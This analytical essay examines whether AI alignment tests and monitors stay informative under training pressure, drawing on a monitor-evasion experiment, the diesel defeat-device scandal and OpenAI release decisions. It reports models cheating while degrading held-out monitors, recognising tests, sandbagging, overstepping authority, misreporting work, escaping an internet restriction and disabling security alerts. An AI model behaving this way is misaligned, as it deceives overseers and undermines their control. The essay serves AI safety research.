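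Researchers on Kokotajlo's side reply that this argument rests on an unchecked assumption, that training produced good behaviour rather than hidden misbehaviour. A held-out test is supposed to reveal which it produced, but if a developer has trained on every detector, both kinds of model pass them all. These researchers also object to the demand for a detailed account of how the training could go wrong. In their view, when a developer optimises hard against a detector and it stops finding problems, the obvious explanation is that the problems are still there, and the developer should have to show otherwise.

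The essay's best answer is that reserving a test helps developers detect a bad model but doesn't help them train a good one. If developers never train on anything close to the thinking they want in dangerous situations, they may not get it. Similarly, parents don't leave some of a child's faults uncorrected to find out whether the rest of the upbringing worked. In the odds form used earlier, training on more proxies may raise the base odds enough to justify weaker tests. The essay also argues that developers can draw some conclusions from the training set-up, although it concedes that intuitions about the results of training are often poor.

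Much of the disagreement concerns everyday faults, such as sloppy work and cheating on tasks. The essay focuses on training these away, and generally opposes deploying a model caught scheming (secretly working against its developers). One critic replied that training away everyday faults worries him most. Developers have commercial reasons to correct these faults continually, and each correction that relies on the model's reasoning may make that reasoning less useful for detecting a scheming model later.

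Kokotajlo's side has the better logical case for keeping at least one independent test, and the essay hardly disputes it. But Kokotajlo's condition is hard to meet. If training on answers changes the reasoning, ordinary training may already be too similar to the reserved test. Both sides need to know how far training on one check damages another, which researchers can measure.

### An experiment on held-out checks

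In July 2026, Aether Research, an AI safety group, trained Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on short programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Each attempt earned a reward for passing the task's test, minus a penalty based on one check's suspicion score. The other checks were held out of training, and in control runs no check affected the reward.

Four of the six checks were language-model monitors. A weaker and a stronger model were each run on the answer alone and on the answer with the reasoning. The other two checks were probes that measured the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. A probe could therefore get worse only because the text had changed, not because training had rearranged the model's internals.

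Aether measured each monitor's discrimination as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen case of cheating a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest attempt. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. At the start, the weaker monitor scored about 0.9 and the stronger one about 0.99.

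In one run, the penalty came from the weaker monitor that read both reasoning and answers. The stronger monitor with the same access was held out, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. Given 1,000 pairs of one cheating and one honest attempt, it would have ranked about four pairs in the wrong order before training and 190 after. If the scores for cheating and honest work follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold so that 1% of honest attempts raise an alarm, the monitor would have caught 92% of the cheating before training and 14% after. An alarm would still be good evidence of cheating, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence of honest work. The weaker monitors and both probes were no better than chance by the end of that run.

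Aether presents this run as a case study. The averages are less uniform, and they cover only runs in which the model cheated on more than 10% of tasks at some point.

| Check used in training | Average effect on the discrimination of other checks |
|---|---|
| A probe | All the language-model monitors got considerably worse |
| A weaker monitor | The probes got worse |
| A stronger monitor | Most other checks seemed to improve |

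In the last row, training against a good check sometimes made the other checks better at distinguishing cheating from honest work, which counts against the expectation that selecting on one measure makes related measures less informative. In some comparisons, a check used in training also lost less of this ability than the held-out checks did, and Aether cannot explain why. Before the experiment, the researchers could not have predicted whether training on monitors would help or harm the probes, or vice versa.

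These results come from one small model in one setting, trained a few dozen times, and many of the error bars are wide. Aether warns against relying on any individual effect. The evidence for spillover in general is stronger than the evidence for any row of the table, because it doesn't depend on which pairs of checks interfere most. We don't yet know how often a frontier developer's checks would interfere with one another.

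Most checks also became slightly worse at distinguishing cheating from honest attempts in the control runs, where none of them affected the reward. This is probably because the model's behaviour changed as it learned to cheat more often, so its attempts no longer resembled those on which the researchers had first assessed the checks. Keeping a check out of training therefore does not guarantee that it stays valid, and a developer who cites a held-out check needs separate evidence that it still works on the trained model.

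Aether recommends that developers have experimental or theoretical grounds for expecting a held-out check to stay informative during training. It also found that checks tended to become less informative gradually, so a developer who consults them a few times during training is more likely to notice the decline than one who waits until the end. Stopping the run is a safer response to a bad result than changing the training, which would turn the check into feedback.

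Outside researchers have begun to examine whether the chain of thought still works as a check at OpenAI. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months, with access to training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. It will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and, separately, whether the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

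## Release decisions that depend on a test: diesel cars and GPT-6.1 Astra

Apollo's assessors have to judge OpenAI's models before anyone knows how those models will behave over years of use, whereas the outcome for diesel cars is already known. Manufacturers could sell a car in the United States or Europe only if the model passed a laboratory emissions test, in which the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. A test that decides whether a product may go on sale is a release gate. It is meant to work as a filter, but every manufacturer knew the emissions test years in advance and could design for it.

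### Cars that passed in the laboratory

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads and measured their emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases that US law limits. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens also met the limit when tested on laboratory rollers. Approval did not depend on the road measurements, so manufacturers had no reason to design a car around them.

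In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation. It found that about 482,000 Volkswagen and Audi cars had software designed to recognise the official test and run the emissions controls fully only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. US law calls such a component a defeat device. Regulators have used the term for about fifty years, according to *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026).

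The notice came sixteen months after the university published its report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still emitted far too much. According to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. By then the road measurements were influencing approval, but they had been informative when the researchers made them, and regulators could use them against cars whose designs were already final.

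Diesel cars could exceed the emissions limit on the road without software like Volkswagen's. The UK government tested 37 popular diesel cars in 2016 and found no evidence of similar software in other manufacturers' cars, yet the newest models averaged about six times the European limit on the road. Some manufacturers had set the emissions controls to do less in cold weather, which they said protected the engine, and the laboratory test was run at warm temperatures. Whatever the manufacturers' motive, passing the laboratory test had become poor evidence that a car would have low emissions on the road in winter.

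### Road driving as part of approval

The European Union then made a road test a binding part of approval for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. In the test, the car carries measuring equipment through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. The laboratory limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. On the road, the EU at first allowed 168 milligrams, or 2.1 times the laboratory limit. From 2020 it allowed new types about 114 milligrams, or 1.43 times the limit, a margin meant to cover the lower precision of portable equipment.

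Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars but play no part in approving them, have recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars approved under the road rules than from earlier cars built to the same laboratory limit. The road test selects designs, and manufacturers know it is coming and develop cars to pass it. All three routes are therefore open, and the strict claim implies that the road test should have lost its value.

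The road test probably stayed informative because it closely matches what regulators care about. The easiest way to keep exhaust clean through an hour and a half of unpredictable traffic is to fit controls that work in traffic. The roadside data cannot show how much of the improvement the test caused, because the test was introduced alongside fines, prosecutions and better exhaust treatment. The test covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a pass is weaker evidence about emissions outside that range.

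### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

An AI developer usually runs its own release gate and sets its own threshold. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved the release of its most advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would rely on external tools when that was unsafe.

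Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. These reports include neither scores nor a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short.

Jain also described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks and should persist on 80 of them and stop to ask on the other 20. An older model gives up on 16 of the 80 and oversteps on 2 of the 20. A more persistent model gives up on 4 and oversteps on 6. Total errors fall from 18 to 10, but overstepping triples. A developer who looked only at total errors would release the more persistent model, and would need a separate test to see the increase in overstepping.

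The failure is also evidence that training had not taught OpenAI's models to pass its tests regardless of behaviour. If it had, the tests would probably not have stopped a flagship model days before its planned launch. The result may have been a false alarm, but it showed that the tests could still fail a model OpenAI wanted to sell, whereas Volkswagen's diesels had passed the laboratory emissions test.

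On 20 September, an OpenAI model got around a restriction on internet access during training, which led OpenAI to pause training of its most capable models. OpenAI said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint.

### How a failed gate becomes feedback

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and put it through more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. The test results can then shape the next candidate, because the developer knows which tests the model failed, can change the training accordingly, and can run the same tests again. If OpenAI had deleted the model and started again from an unrelated recipe, the tests would have acted only as a filter.

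Suppose a model oversteps its authority in 10% of risky situations, and the tests cover only kinds of situation that make up 30% of the risky ones in real use. One fix teaches the model to ask whenever its authority is unclear, and overstepping falls to 2% in all risky situations. Another teaches it to ask only in situations like those in the tests, so overstepping falls to 2% there but stays at 10% elsewhere. Both versions overstep in 2% of the tests, but in real use the first oversteps in 2% of risky situations and the second in 7.6% (0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10%). The developer may have produced the second fix while intending the first.

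OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published after the release of GPT-6.2, explains that when the company finds a way in which a model fails, it often builds a fixed test for that failure. It tracks the results across generations of models and uses such tests to check whether fixes work. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also counts signs of misalignment and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The measurements therefore influence how OpenAI makes its models, even if no test serves directly as a reward.

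OpenAI also reuses particular tests across its system cards, the safety reports published alongside models. "Respecting Auto-Review" and "Respecting Warnings" appear in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. "Blocker Deception" appears in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026).

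Tests with the same name may differ. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Without the older model's results on the new tests, readers could mistake a change in the tests for a change in the models.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The plan to reuse the shelved model and the short interval make it reasonable to guess that GPT-6.2 was developed from it, but these reports do not establish this. They also do not establish that OpenAI adjusted the training in response to the particular tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

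The results for GPT-6.2 suggest that its developer did not simply train it until it passed the tests GPT-6.1 had failed. According to passages of the card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that imitate long working tasks, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Communication with the user was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so a model trained narrowly on those tests should have done especially well there.

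GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honest reporting, and OpenAI held it back. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one kind of honest reporting, but OpenAI released it. The second shortfall may have been much smaller, or better results elsewhere may have outweighed it. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI lowered its standard for release. A lower standard would make a pass weaker evidence, even if the test were as good as ever.

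An outside test suggests that the new model rarely resorts to reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in tests by Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. Its result, like the West Virginia measurements, came from outside the approval process. But the result covers only reward hacking, not whether the model stays within its authority or reports obstacles honestly.

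### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because it learns from huge amounts of text and from training tasks that resemble tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Ferrara cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

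Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 5% of real conversations, an AUROC of 0.83 means it will recognise about 38% of tests, assuming its levels of suspicion in tests and in real conversations follow bell curves of equal width. The measured misbehaviour rate will then be 6.2%, while the rate in use is 9.5%. If the next generation recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate will drop to 1%, which would look like a large improvement to the developer even though the rate in use is still 9.5%.

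Ferrara argues that many such cases share the structure of a defeat device and proposes three conditions for one in an AI system. Some property of the input must distinguish tests from real use, the system's behaviour must change with that property without the system or its operators disclosing it, and the change must make the system look better on the test's stated criterion. The definition does not mention intention, so it covers both mechanisms that engineers installed and those that arose in training. It excludes a model that openly refuses a request because it looks like a test, since that model discloses the change. It also excludes a model that merely gets worse on unfamiliar material.

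The conditions are helpful, but Ferrara applies them generously. He counts the Llama 4 Maverick episode, although Meta's announcement called the ranked version experimental, so it is doubtful that Meta concealed the switch. He also counts models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. To include them, he has to treat a low score as success on the stated criterion because it improves the chance of approval. The few demonstrations he cites are not enough to support his larger claim that ordinary training predictably leads models to behave differently under test.

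Awareness of a test does not always improve the score, either. OpenAI studied models that often engage in metagaming, its term for reasoning about how an evaluation works or what its designers want. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This surprised OpenAI, since one might expect a model to behave better when it recognizes a test. Its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on how the model interprets the test. For example, a model might ignore a warning during a test because it treats the warning as part of a puzzle, but respect it in production. This is not a defeat device under Ferrara's third condition, because the test makes the model look worse than it is.

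In the same study, models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production. The test could therefore still distinguish better models from worse ones, even though it was miscalibrated as an estimate of how often models ignore warnings. Reardon and colleagues found that state school tests were still informative in this way when compared with NAEP. A release gate also needs the measured rate to be accurate, because it compares that rate with a threshold such as "no more than 2% of warnings ignored".

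GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, so their similar alignment scores are hard to interpret. If awareness makes a model behave better in tests, the similar scores probably hide worse behaviour in use. If it makes a model behave worse in tests, as OpenAI found with warnings, they may hide an improvement. thezvi takes the first view and expects tests to become more misleading over time, so that a model needs rising scores just to show that its behaviour has not worsened. OpenAI's finding is a reason to be cautious about that view, though it covers only one kind of behaviour.

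Tests of dangerous abilities have the reverse problem, because a low score can let a developer release a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's own tests of biological risk found little change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra, with small losses on some tests and small gains on others. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found mixed results, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. thezvi's best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and held back, and he sees further signs of this in its answers to SecureBio. But the disagreement alone is weak evidence that the model held back, because four assessments with different tasks could easily disagree about a model that was doing its best.

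OpenAI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. It takes a fixed set of production conversations, with identifying details removed, and has each model continue them from the same point. When the task involves tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses using a snapshot of the files and a record of the original session. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal that the task is a test, and that newer models may recognise artificial environments that earlier models did not. A test can therefore lose its value as models become more capable, even if nobody uses it to select models.

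### What results on routine tasks can support

OpenAI based its claim that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol partly on Astra receiving fewer flags in simulated coding tasks. An essay on the launch, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that counts of flags on everyday tasks cannot support general claims about alignment, whether OpenAI or Anthropic makes them.

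A calculation supports the essay's argument. Even if a model had behaved perfectly on all 54,000 simulated tasks, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves less than about once in 18,000 tasks of that kind. A model that does ten million such tasks a day could still misbehave more than 500 times daily. The calculation also doesn't cover tasks of a different kind, such as one in which the model has an unusual opportunity to cause harm.

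The two models ranked the other way on a different kind of test. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Both results may be correct. Astra could behave better in everyday coding and worse in a cyber exercise, in which case there is no single answer to which model is better aligned, and which one looks safer depends on the choice of tests. But the essay goes too far if it means that routine tests are useless, because most of a coding model's work is routine.

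Some faults also appear only in use. OpenAI reports that after a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Few test designers would have anticipated that misunderstanding. But rare failures may take a long time to appear during monitoring in use, and the safeguards that block a bad action also hide what the model would have done next.

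OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to find rare failures earlier. The agents repeatedly change the task and watch the response. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because the auditor has picked the conditions most likely to produce it. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI builds a new one to fill it, which can then guide later fixes.

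OpenAI bases release decisions on audits, monitoring and experiments as well as test scores, and warns that the evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not suffice for the next. Giving each score less weight resembles Frankel and Kartik's advice on manipulable data, but in their model the benefit comes from committing to the weights, and OpenAI has not committed to particular ones.

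### Many rounds of selection by the same test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a computer model borrowed from evolutionary biology to study what happens when developers choose AI models by alignment tests generation after generation. A single release decision reveals little about this. Each simulated AI model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has an alignment signal, which measures how good it makes the model look on the test, and a true value, which measures how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation.

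In the simplest version, Eicher varied the correlation between signal and value. The average true value at the end was about zero (−0.03) when the two were unrelated and 0.40 when they matched perfectly. The final test scores were between about 0.39 and 0.43 in every case, so a developer who looked only at scores would have reported about the same progress with a worthless test as with a perfect one.

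The initial share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, where ρ is the correlation. With ρ = 0, the share starts at 25%, and selection raised it to about 35%. If selection removed every belief that looked bad, the share would be 50%. The share rises even though nothing in the simulation tries to deceive anyone, because selection removes beliefs that look bad, whether or not they are harmful, and harmful beliefs that look good make up more of what remains. With ρ = 0.8, the share starts at about 10%, and Eicher found that the outcome varied from run to run even at correlations this high.

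Eicher also changed how strongly the test score affected a model's chance of being copied. This made little difference to the final average true value, which was between 0.17 and 0.23 at every strength tested. Weaker selection mainly took longer to get there. This counts against the small-influence version of the principle, at least if the same test stays in use indefinitely, because reducing the test's influence would delay the damage without preventing it.

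A later version draws beliefs from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive groups look equally good on the test, and the neutral group looks worse. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive group, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive, which Eicher calls troubling. But the 32% includes any belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever group it came from. Some neutral beliefs fit that description from the start because their average value is only slightly above zero, so selection caused only part of the increase.

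In the most elaborate version of the simulation, new beliefs can appear by mutation and the test can change. Eicher found significantly less deception, without a loss in test scores, only when mutation was combined with adaptive tests and with evaluators who became better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones. OpenAI already does something like adaptive testing when it turns audit findings into new tests. Improving the evaluators is harder. Eicher can raise the correlation between signal and value directly in the simulation, but a developer has to find a better measure and some way of knowing that it is better.

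The simulation leaves out models that recognise tests and developers who check how a model behaves in use, as OpenAI does and as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. It therefore cannot predict how quickly a real set of alignment tests would lose its value. It does identify a rising test score as a warning sign when there is no matching improvement on a measure taken outside the test.
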